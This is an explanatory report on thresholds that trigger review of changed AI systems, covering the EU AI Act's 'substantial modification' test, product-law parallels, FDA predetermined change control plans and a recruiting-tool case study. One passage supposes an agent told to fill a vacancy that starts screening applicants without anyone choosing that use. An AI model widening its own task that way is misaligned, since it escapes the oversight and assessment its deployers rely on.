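# Thresholds of Meaningful Change as Triggers for AI Oversight and Review

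## The parts of a change trigger

In much oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a regulator or company examines a system once, then examines it again only when a change seems large enough to justify the work. A change trigger is a rule that starts such a review when a change, measured against a baseline, passes a threshold. Change triggers appear in product law, in AI developers' own safety policies, and in software that must stop and ask a person before it acts.

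Recruitment is one example. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual screening tool as a pipeline that extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, turns it into numerical vectors, scores how well each applicant fits and ranks the applicants into a shortlist. A human recruiter then chooses from the shortlist. The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so a tool of this kind needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, before it goes on sale.

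*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) follows one such tool after its sale. A retailer buys it to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, the purpose for which it passed its assessment. The personnel department retrains it from time to time on the latest twelve months of applications. In another version of the case, the department also uses the tool to evaluate employees for promotion, and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records that were not in its original training data. Suppose the retailer then connects the tool to its mail server so that it automatically emails candidates interview invitations and rejections. Which of these changes should start a review?

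Retraining looks like maintenance, though Schnurr points out that it may slightly shift the tool's performance across demographic groups. Using the tool for promotions makes a stronger case for review, because nobody assessed it for that use. In Schnurr's example, this new use comes with a feature for analysing video, and he thinks the two together would probably count as a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change that requires a fresh assessment. The email change is harder to classify. The ranking may stay the same, but the score now affects applicants without a recruiter's review, and *Update Opacity* (2026) lists a move from decision support to automated decisions among its examples of a changed purpose. Schnurr also describes a less visible change, in which the department lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, changing who gets interviews without altering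 the code or the training data.

Under the Act's definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, the vendor is the provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the retailer is the deployer, the party that uses a system in its own work. If the retailer trains the existing model further instead of building a new one, it is fine-tuning the model, which usually takes far less computing power than the original training. Once the tool sends email, it is also an agent, an AI system that acts through other software with little human involvement in each step.

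### Baseline, measure, threshold, consequence

Every change trigger has these four parts, and people who disagree about a trigger may be disagreeing about any one of them.

The baseline is the state that a change is measured against. For the retrained tool, it is naturally the version that passed the assessment. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) interprets the AI Act to mean that the conformity assessment defines the system's purpose and what counts as working properly, and that later versions either match that description or do not. However, the provider writes much of the description. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment, and that this choice determines in advance how much reassessment will be required and of whom. Some systems have no such baseline. For example, a general-purpose chat assistant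 that a personnel department starts using to compare candidates never had an assessed purpose. A baseline can also become hard to track. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the model name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the underlying model went through ten documented releases. A customer who tested "deepseek-chat" at the start and end of that period tested different models.

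The measure determines which differences count. Ferrario gives the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into low and high priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. The provider insists that the system is the same, and a trigger that measured only accuracy would not start a reassessment, because accuracy stays stable. But clinicians find that the explanations for different patients have become useless in conversations with families, and many of them want a full reassessment.

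The threshold is the amount or kind of change at which review begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom and written by a working group, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more regulatory scrutiny to whatever exceeds a set value of some quantity. A threshold can also be non-numeric, such as "any use outside the assessed purpose."

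The consequence is what happens when a change crosses the threshold, and it need not be a full review. Abraham and Bucknall propose a graded scheme. A marked shift in a model's capabilities, or in what it refuses to do, would lead to a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a large fixed set of prompts would lead to an update of the documentation. A change to a surrounding component, such as a safety filter or the provider's standing instructions to the model, would lead to a logged disclosure. The threshold can be lower when the consequence takes less work. A company can log every change, but few could repeat a full assessment every time somebody edits a settings menu.

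Retraining the recruiting tool and using it for promotions are changes to a system. An email to a candidate is a change that an agent makes in the world, and its baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing. Such changes can also be far more frequent, since a retailer might update the tool four times a year and send four hundred emails in a morning. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, observe that an agent implicitly decides, with every action, to go ahead instead of asking a person. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, sort such actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage a wrong one would do. Alignment researchers have also tried impact penalties, which lower an action's score according to how much the action changes the world. The four parts apply in all these cases, as some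 invented triggers for the recruiting tool show.

| Change | Baseline | Measure | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on recent applications | The assessed version | Each applicant group's chance of reaching the shortlist | A shift of more than two percentage points | Repeat the fairness tests |
| Use for promotions | The purpose stated in the assessment | Whether the new use fits that purpose | Any use outside it | A new assessment |
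| Email to candidates | No message sent | What the message commits the retailer to, and whether a later message could correct it | Any offer or rejection | A recruiter approves the message first |

### Direct measures and proxies

The retailer could get a direct measure of how much retraining has changed its tool by running the same thousand old applications through both versions and comparing the shortlists. It could also use a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the change that matters. For example, it could record how many new applications went into the retraining, or how many hours the computer ran, and assume that more of either means more change.

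Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, draw the same distinction for general-purpose models. The direct approach tests the original and altered models extensively and compares what they can do or how they answer. The proxy approach records the money, computing power, and amount and variety of data used in the alteration. It is generally faster and cheaper, but Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that only experiments can show whether such figures predict a change in behaviour. The figures may not, because some fine-tuning methods achieve more than others with the same resources. Adding skills to a model is also much harder than removing them, so an amount of computing too small to teach a model much might still remove a skill.

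Some changes barely register on proxies such as cost, computing power and data. Quantisation, which stores a model's internal numbers at lower precision, can affect its behaviour, but Pacchiardi and colleagues mark all three proxies as inapplicable to it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a deployer might exploit such a gap by steering a model with text prompts instead of fine-tuning it. This method, known as prompt-tuning, may need only a few examples. Even where the effect is the same as fine-tuning, the deployer could argue that the system has not changed enough to count.

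Proxies are useful partly because they are available earlier. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out, a developer can estimate training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, before training starts. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and evidence of downstream effects arrives later still, so a duty that has to apply during training cannot depend on either. The same report also considers how hard a quantity is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it, and concludes that compute, if regulators use it at all, may work best as an easy first filter for cases that deserve a closer look. On that view, a proxy determines who must take the direct test but does not replace it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes thresholds on risk, capability and compute, ordered roughly from the most relevant to the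 easiest to measure.

### Rules, standards and the lack of a natural cut-off

A threshold may be a fixed rule or a standard that someone applies case by case. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses the common example of a 65-mile-per-hour speed limit, which is a rule because a driver who goes faster has broken the law regardless of other circumstances. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) contrasts such a limit with a ban on excessively high speeds in bad weather, which is a standard because someone has to judge what was excessive. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content: lawmakers determine what a rule requires before people act, while the content of a standard is determined afterwards.

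"Review the tool if any group's chance of reaching the shortlist moves by more than two percentage points" is a rule. The retailer can check it on the day of retraining. But it is bound to catch some harmless shifts and miss some harmful ones, and critics of rules worry about this over- and underinclusiveness. It would miss a change that made the tool rank applicants by the typeface of their CVs but left every group's rate unchanged. "Review the tool after any material change" is a standard, and it would cover the typeface. But the retailer may learn only months later, from a regulator or a court, that a change was material. Many of the triggers that now govern AI are standards, and Abraham and Bucknall find that phrases such as "material change" and "substantial modification" seldom come with clear behavioural thresholds. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* reports that some legal scholars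 expect the distinction between rules and standards to fade once algorithms can set a limit for each driver and each situation. Perhaps it will, but somebody would still have to tell the algorithm how much risk is acceptable.

This difficulty is general, because most risks vary continuously but a threshold puts each case on one side or the other. American law applies heightened scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets, though a bank with $249 billion is much the same sort of institution. Likewise, nothing special happens to the recruiting tool between a shift of 1.9 points and one of 2.1. The retailer cannot avoid the problem by reviewing every difference above zero, because many models produce their answers partly at random, and even an unaltered model will differ from itself on some inputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered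 model becomes a distinct one. They decline to name a number, which they regard as mostly a matter of policy, but they suggest finding out how many altered models each candidate threshold would catch. With that information, a regulator would at least know the effect of each choice.

### When a review is worth its cost

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. For a program that screens an agent's proposed actions, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) defines a miss as a dangerous action that goes ahead without review, and a false alarm as a safe action that is sent to a person. The same terms apply to changes to a system. Making the threshold stricter, so that smaller changes trigger review, reduces misses but increases false alarms. The two errors are rarely equally serious. Turan scores a false alarm at 1 and the worst kind of miss at 50, and acknowledges that this ratio is a chosen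 value.

A little arithmetic turns such costs into a condition for a worthwhile review. Let p be the chance that a change is harmful, L the loss if it is, q the chance that a review catches the harm in time, and c the cost of the review. Without a review the expected loss is p × L. With one, the organisation pays c for certain and still suffers the harms that the reviewer overlooks, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − q) × L. The review is the cheaper course when

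p × q × L > c.

As an illustration, if a harmful change costs 10,000, a review costs 1 and reviewers catch 90% of harms, then review is worthwhile once p exceeds 1 / 9,000, or about 0.011%. At exactly that point, 10,000 reviews would cost 10,000 and prevent one loss of 10,000 on average. The organisation would break even although almost every review would be a false alarm, so a high rate of false alarms does not prove that a threshold is too strict.

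The other quantities matter just as much. If the review costs 100 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 0.011% to about 1.1%. If the review still costs 1 but reviewers catch only one harm in ten, the threshold rises from 0.011% to 0.1%. If reviewers approve everything, q is zero and no review is worth having, however dangerous the change.

Several recent papers use versions of this condition. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) assumes that review always works. With a 30% chance that an answer is faulty, review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not if it costs 40%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju reach the same result for an agent deciding whether to ask a person. If a wrong action costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*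 (2026) gives every reviewed item a fixed chance r of still being wrong afterwards. In the notation used here, review is then worthwhile only when p is greater than r + c / L, so even a free review does harm when the reviewer leaves more errors than the machine made.

The answer also depends on what counts as one change. Suppose that each email from the recruiting tool has a 0.005% chance of doing harm, with the same loss, cost and catch rate as before. Reviewing a single email prevents an expected loss of 0.45 and costs 1, so it is not worthwhile. Ten thousand such emails, however, have an expected loss of 5,000. If one review of the email feature before launch costs 500 and removes 90% of that loss, it prevents an expected loss of 4,500 and is well worth doing. The retailer may therefore have good reason to review the change to the system but not most of the resulting actions.

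The inputs still have to be estimated. For a new kind of change, p is often unknown, and finding it out may be the main purpose of the review. L is also hard to estimate, because a wrongful rejection has no market price. The applicant bears that loss, while the retailer bears c. A retailer that counts only its own losses will set L low, and the condition will then lead it to review less than its applicants would want.

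## Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a substantial modification needs a new conformity assessment, even if the retailer would judge the review not worth its cost. Article 3(23) defines "substantial modification" by a standard rather than a number, so somebody has to judge each change against the definition's wording.

### The definition, element by element

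The definition of substantial modification, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* page reproduces, sets three conditions. The change must come after the provider places the system on the market or puts it into service. The provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial conformity assessment. And it must either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (the compliance limb) or modify the intended purpose for which the system was assessed (the purpose limb).

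A provider places a system on the market by first making it available in the EU, and puts it into service by supplying it for first use. Until then, the provider can rebuild the system as often as it likes. Testing can make this boundary unclear because providers often test new versions on a random share of their existing users. As Schnurr explains, the Act exempts testing before a system is placed on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Such an experiment could therefore count as developing the next version or as deploying a modified system. Article 60 permits real-world tests of high-risk systems but requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

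The second condition excludes predetermined changes, which the provider described and assessed in advance. The same update might therefore be a substantial modification of one provider's tool but not of another's, depending on what each provider documented beforehand.

The compliance part of the definition refers to Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Read literally, "affected" would cover changes of any size, for better or worse, including retraining that makes a tool slightly more accurate. A more sensible reading is that a change affects compliance when the old evidence no longer shows that the system meets the requirements. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader than the definition because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance,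 such as a new operating system or software architecture.

Schnurr wants official guidance to narrow this part of the definition. He suggests looking for new functions that bring new or greater risks, and for significant effects on performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. The word "significant" would add a threshold that the definition lacks. He also points out that such changes can occur outside the model, in its tools, safety filters or human oversight arrangements. For example, a retailer that stops asking recruiters to check the shortlist has changed its human oversight, which the Act regulates, without altering any code.

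For the purpose limb, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material are the evidence for it. A provider that advertises its tool for "all your hiring" may find it hard to argue later that the assessed purpose was narrower.

### Who must do what after a modification

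The new conformity assessment required by Article 43(4) can sometimes be done internally. For high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, Ferrario describes two routes, an internal control procedure and an assessment by an independent body.

Article 25 determines who has to arrange the assessment. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. A third party also becomes the provider if it gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A retailer that bought its recruiting tool as a deployer can therefore take on the duties of the company that built it. Breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue, according to *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025).

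The retailer would need the vendor's help to show that the software complies. Article 25 obliges the original provider to supply information, technical access and other assistance, unless that provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. But Schnurr finds no direct duty on the modifier to tell the original provider about the change, so the vendor may not know that it must cooperate. The retailer also has an obvious reason to decide that its change was minor. Ferrario likewise warns that vague criteria could encourage companies to exploit the ambiguity to avoid reassessment.

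### The test in EU product law

The idea is older than AI regulation. European product law already had to decide when an altered product becomes a different one, and the Commission's "Blue Guide" of 2022, a non-binding notice on EU product rules, sets out three criteria. As Schnurr reports them, a modification produces a new product if:

1. it changes the original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
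2. the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased; and
3. somebody makes the product available or puts it into service.

All three of the Blue Guide's criteria must hold, whereas either part of the AI Act's definition is enough. A new purpose therefore suffices under the Act even if the new use is safer than the old one, while under the Blue Guide it matters only if the hazard changes or the risk increases. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is closer to the Blue Guide because an unplanned change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The AI Act's wording should therefore produce fewer misses than the Blue Guide's criteria but more false alarms.

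The closest parallel is the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected hardware and software. Its definition of substantial modification also covers a change that either affects compliance with the law's cybersecurity requirements or modifies the assessed purpose. The Commission's non-binding guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, adopted on 27 July 2026, explains how to apply this test to software. Several law firms have summarised the guidance.

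According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, an update that neither changes the intended purpose nor introduces new security risks will not usually be substantial. Even a security fix can be a substantial modification, however, if, for example, it opens a new externally reachable interface that the original risk assessment did not foresee. The law firm SKW Schwarz lists further factors, including new communication channels, external dependencies and attack scenarios. It also reports an example from the guidance in which an update allows a system that previously only displayed data from machines to control them. The update is a substantial modification because it changes the system's intended use.

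By analogy with that example, the purpose limb applies to the recruiting tool that starts to email rejections, because the tool used to display a ranking and now acts on it. The compliance limb probably applies too, because the change removes a point at which a human could intervene.

The analogy is limited, partly because the Cyber Resilience Act covers software that users install but generally not software that they reach only through a browser, so many recruiting tools may fall outside it. Its risk factors also concern attackers. Retraining that halves older applicants' chances of an interview opens no interface and enables no attack, so a reviewer using the cybersecurity list would not flag it. Schnurr therefore recommends the guidance more for its method than for its thresholds. The method is to list factors and give worked examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial.

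### The recruitment case and its variants

Schnurr's case, written for the Brussels think tank CERRE in June 2026, starts with a tool assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined competency profile. The following applies the definition to the original case and its four variants.

| Change | Limb engaged | Who would arrange any new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Use for promotions, with staff records and video analysis | Purpose and compliance | The retailer |
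| Use for every job the retailer advertises | Purpose, and possibly compliance | The retailer |
| Retraining on the latest twelve months of applications | Compliance | The retailer |
| New scoring weights and a lower shortlist cut-off | Compliance | The retailer |
| A newer general-purpose model underneath | Compliance | The vendor |

The answer is fairly clear only for the first change. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and Schnurr treats a shift from one listed use to another as presumably substantial. The staff records and the video feature strengthen the case that this change is substantial.

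Extending the tool to every advertised job keeps it within a single listed use, recruitment, and Schnurr considers it ambiguous whether this is a substantial modification. The wording of the Act points towards a modification, because the intended purpose includes the specific context of use and the assessment named entry-level jobs. The extension also raises a practical concern, since a profile that works for shelf-stackers may rank accountants badly. Yet if the vendor had described the purpose as "ranking job applicants", the retailer could make the same extension without changing the purpose.

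With routine retraining, it is hard to tell how large a change must be to matter. The Act requires appropriate data governance and accuracy, but it gives no figure for deciding whether, for example, a fall in the proportion of women on the shortlist from 48% to 46% affects compliance. It also matters whether the vendor planned for the retraining. A vendor whose assessment covered regular retraining by its own engineers, followed by fairness tests, probably did not foresee retraining by a personnel department that runs no tests.

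The scoring weights raise a different problem. The vendor supplied the settings menu and must have expected customers to use it, but it may not have assessed the tool at every setting. If the vendor tested a range of weights and cut-offs and told customers to stay within it, only a retailer that went outside it would have made an unforeseen change. Without a stated range, the definition gives little help in deciding which changes were unforeseen.

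In the last variant, the vendor replaces the underlying model and the tool's predictive accuracy changes significantly. The vendor remains the provider, and the compliance limb is clearly relevant because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements. It is unclear whether the vendor's original assessment anticipated the swap. Higher average accuracy would not settle the matter, because the new model could still treat some groups of applicants worse. If the underlying model's developer replaces it under the same name, as DeepSeek did, the vendor may not notice that there is a change to assess.

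### Is a modified system a new system?

Recital 128 calls for another assessment of a substantially modified system and treats it as "a new AI system", which raises the philosophical question of when a changed thing is still the same thing. Ferrario approaches this question through a theory of artefacts that the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas published in 2009. On their account, an artefact can keep its identity when its parts change, because its identity depends on its function and on the setting, including the norms and expectations, in which people design and use it.

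Ferrario adapts this to AI by adding two concepts. A system's trustworthiness profile is the set of commitments that define its proper working, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability. Its trustworthiness level measures how well it meets them at a given time. A system remains the same between two dates if its function, profile and level are the same on both. In the hospital case, the added fairness constraints and new explanations changed the profile, and the month of retraining probably lowered the level. Unless the provider had planned for all these changes, the hospital now has a different system, and the clinicians who wanted a reassessment were right.

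The criterion matches the Act's structure well, but taken strictly it is far too sensitive. If the levels must be equal, even a tiny change in accuracy creates a new system, and so does an improvement. Ferrario softens the criterion by dividing the possible scores into plateaus, such as high, medium and low. Movement within a plateau does not count, but crossing a boundary may call for reassessment. This is workable, but someone must decide where the boundaries lie.

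Combining several commitments into one level can also hide a decline in one of them. Suppose a provider averages two scores out of 100, one for accuracy and one for fairness, and retraining moves them from 80 and 80 to 92 and 68. The average is still 80, so the system counts as the same although its fairness has dropped sharply. The Act does not allow this trade-off, because a high-risk system must meet each requirement. A provider could prevent it by setting a minimum for each commitment, which Ferrario's method permits. But Ferrario also argues that monitoring each commitment separately would cause too many false alarms. On this view, a temporary decline in one commitment may be tolerable if the others stay high, but a regulator applying the Act would have to be stricter.

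There is also reason to doubt that "new" in Recital 128 is a claim about identity. The Blue Guide allows a provider to keep its old tests and documents for aspects that the modification did not touch. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that, under the cybersecurity guidance, a substantial modification does not automatically restart the period during which the manufacturer must handle the product's vulnerabilities. Neither rule would make much sense if the product were new in every respect. The word seems to be a legal device for making somebody responsible for showing again that the product complies. A regulator could apply Article 3(23) on that basis without deciding whether the hospital's old system still exists.

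The Act does not say when two systems in use at the same time count as the same, and Ferrario's analysis is more useful on this question. In one example, an airport authority compares two face-recognition systems from one vendor. They use the same open-source models and have the same accuracy, but one is faster and costs much more. Whether they are the same depends on whether speed is among the commitments in their profiles. The question also matters for safety, because a regulator that finds bias in one retailer's copy of the recruiting tool needs to know whether the finding applies to another retailer's copy, which has since had a year of different retraining. EU medical-device law has rules on when two devices are equivalent, but the AI Act has no corresponding rule for recruiting tools. Ferrario proposes that providers record their purposes, measures and acceptable values in a standard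 form so that an auditor can compare them. This would help whether or not one accepts the underlying philosophy.

### Systems without an assessed baseline

The definition relies on an assessed purpose, which general-purpose systems usually lack. Ferrario asks what ChatGPT's intended purpose might be. Its technical function is to generate text from prompts, whether a user treats it as a therapist or as a reviewer of scientific papers.

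The part of Article 25 on new purposes applies to these systems. It works reasonably well when a company deliberately chooses a new purpose. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company connects a general-purpose chat system to a pipeline that takes in CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not changed the chat system itself.

The rule is harder to apply when the use develops gradually. An employer might give the same assistant to all its staff, and recruiters might begin by using it to summarise CVs and later ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates, while still doing the ranking by hand. University teachers might use an assistant to write exam questions and model answers, but mark the students' work themselves. Schnurr finds it unclear whether any of these uses is close enough to a high-risk purpose for the rule to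 apply. A low threshold could turn thousands of ordinary employers into providers, while a high one could let an assistant influence hiring decisions for years without anyone assessing it for that use.

Some companies try to define a system's purpose themselves. Endal and colleagues describe an IT firm that sells chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 under its own brand. The firm prohibits high-risk uses in its terms and restricts them technically. It concluded that it was not the provider of a high-risk system and had not become the provider of the underlying model. The latter is a separate question, for which the Commission's guidelines use one-third of the original training compute as an indicative threshold.

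The rule is even harder to apply to agents. An agent with access to a company's files and email might start screening applicants as part of a broader task, such as "fill the vacancy in the Lyon shop". Article 25 requires identifying a party that modified the purpose, but the agent may have arrived at this purpose without anyone choosing it. Schnurr thinks the provision suits such cases badly and leaves open whether the agent's provider or the company using it should be responsible. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, published in May 2026, cover connected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. That may help determine whether an agent is high-risk, but it does not provide an assessed version of the agent to compare later changes against.

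Even when systems have a baseline, the test can fail to catch harmful changes if the systems depend on one another. Schnurr imagines a hospital in which one program estimates the risk of surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set the threshold for warning nurses that a patient is deteriorating. The first program's provider releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Judged alone, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the second program has not been validated on the new scores, so its warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Because the definition applies to one system at a time, a harmful change in the combination may not count as a substantial modification, even when every provider has followed the rules.

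### The position in December 2026

None of this binds the retailer or its vendor yet. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies partly to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national assessment bodies. Standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

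Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission planned them for 2026, but no draft appears to have come out by early December. The draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with whether a system is high-risk, as *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) points out. The amended Article 96 sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with other product laws, but no deadline for those on substantial modification. A vendor preparing its first assessment must therefore decide how broadly to describe its tool, and which later changes to plan for, before it knows how the Commission will interpret the definition.

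## Changes planned and approved in advance

A predetermined change is reviewed during the system's first assessment instead of when the change is made. The developer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each one must pass and the limits the changed system must stay within. The reviewer examines this plan together with the original system. Once the reviewer approves the plan, the developer can make the changes it describes without a new review, as long as they pass the tests. Any other change is subject to the ordinary trigger for review.

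The most detailed version comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including software that helps doctors diagnose or treat disease.

### The ordinary US test for a changed device

Many devices reach the US market through a "510(k)", a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under the rules quoted in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. Some devices instead need premarket approval, which is more demanding. With some exceptions, any change to these devices that affects safety or effectiveness requires a supplementary application, even if the effect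 is not significant.

Because the test says "could", the manufacturer has to judge a change's possible effect before it knows the actual one. The test also applies to improvements. Retraining that makes a tumour detector more sensitive may need a new submission, because it affects the detector's effectiveness. If the manufacturer concludes that a change falls below the threshold, it records the change in its own quality files.

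This rule is awkward for a product whose main attraction is that it improves with more data. In December 2022, Congress created an exception by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change that would otherwise need a new 510(k) or a supplement does not need one if it is consistent with a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has approved or cleared.

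### What a US plan contains

The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI is not binding, but it sets out what reviewers expect to see. The current version, from August 2025, recommends the same three elements as the 2024 text: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact.

The description lists a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer must be able to test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from additional scanners, and tuning the device for a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

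The protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release it. It fixes the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers who train the model. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so it can detect small losses that add up over several versions. If a new version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the change. The protocol also covers what the manufacturer will tell users and how it will monitor the device afterwards.

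In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, including the risk of bias, and then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices. One program monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained version that meets these conditions can go straight into use. But if the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this, the manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, a manufacturer of ventilator software makes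 exactly the change it had planned, but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself will usually require a new submission. But the agency does not intend to re-examine changes that a manufacturer made properly under its plan, even when the device comes back for review for another reason.

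Under the law, a company claiming that its new product is equivalent to a device with a plan must compare it with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. The company can use a later version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a subsequent submission.

### An update to a lung-disease program

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from more than 200 related diseases. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at IMVARIA, describe the first update under that plan.

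The update was more than routine retraining. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 combines the original neural network with a second one of a different design, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. If any of these is missing, the program uses version 1.

The plan required version 2 to meet the same minimum standards as version 1, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. (Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the program correctly clears.) Version 2 also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning that the data had to rule out a loss of more than ten percentage points on either measure.

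| Result in 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily. Both intervals include zero, so the study does not show that version 2 is better, but the plan did not require that. The margin was fairly generous, since a ten-point loss of sensitivity would have meant missing about eight more of the 83 patients, out of 300, who had the disease.

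The choice of patients also calls for some caution, because IMVARIA had already used the same 300 to validate version 1. Reusing them makes it possible to compare the versions directly, and none of them were in the training data. But a company that keeps testing new versions on the same patients can learn which kinds of change score well on them, and the test gradually becomes less informative.

### How common the plans are

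*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had such plans. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, and the manufacturers came from nine countries. The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

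It is unclear from the 2024 count whether the 28 plans are narrow or broad. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, but manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. Only 26 of the 168 summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the data, so an outsider would often struggle to judge whether a plan's limits protect every group.

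### The European exemption

The AI Act generally excludes planned changes from its definition of substantial modification, and Article 43(4) adds a specific rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to such a system "and its performance" are not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

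A recruiting tool that adjusts itself after every hiring round fits that description. A tool that a personnel department retrains by hand once a year fits less clearly, and its provider may have to rely on the general wording about planned changes instead. The FDA's guidance avoids this difficulty by covering both automatic and manual updates.

A larger difference is that the Act sets few requirements for the plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of future changes must be. Unlike the FDA, the Act also does not list the contents of a plan. Where the law allows a provider to assess its own conformity, the provider also approves its own plan, whereas in the US a plan takes effect only if the FDA authorizes the device it covers.

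European medical-device law offers some help with ordinary software updates. The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance, MDCG 2020-3, combines a decision flowchart with examples of significant and non-significant software changes, and Schnurr recommends it as a model for the AI Act. However, its purpose is only to help decide whether a device certified under the EU's older directives has changed too much to keep benefiting from transitional rules. For other devices, the main controls on changes are manufacturers' quality systems and the independent bodies that certify devices.

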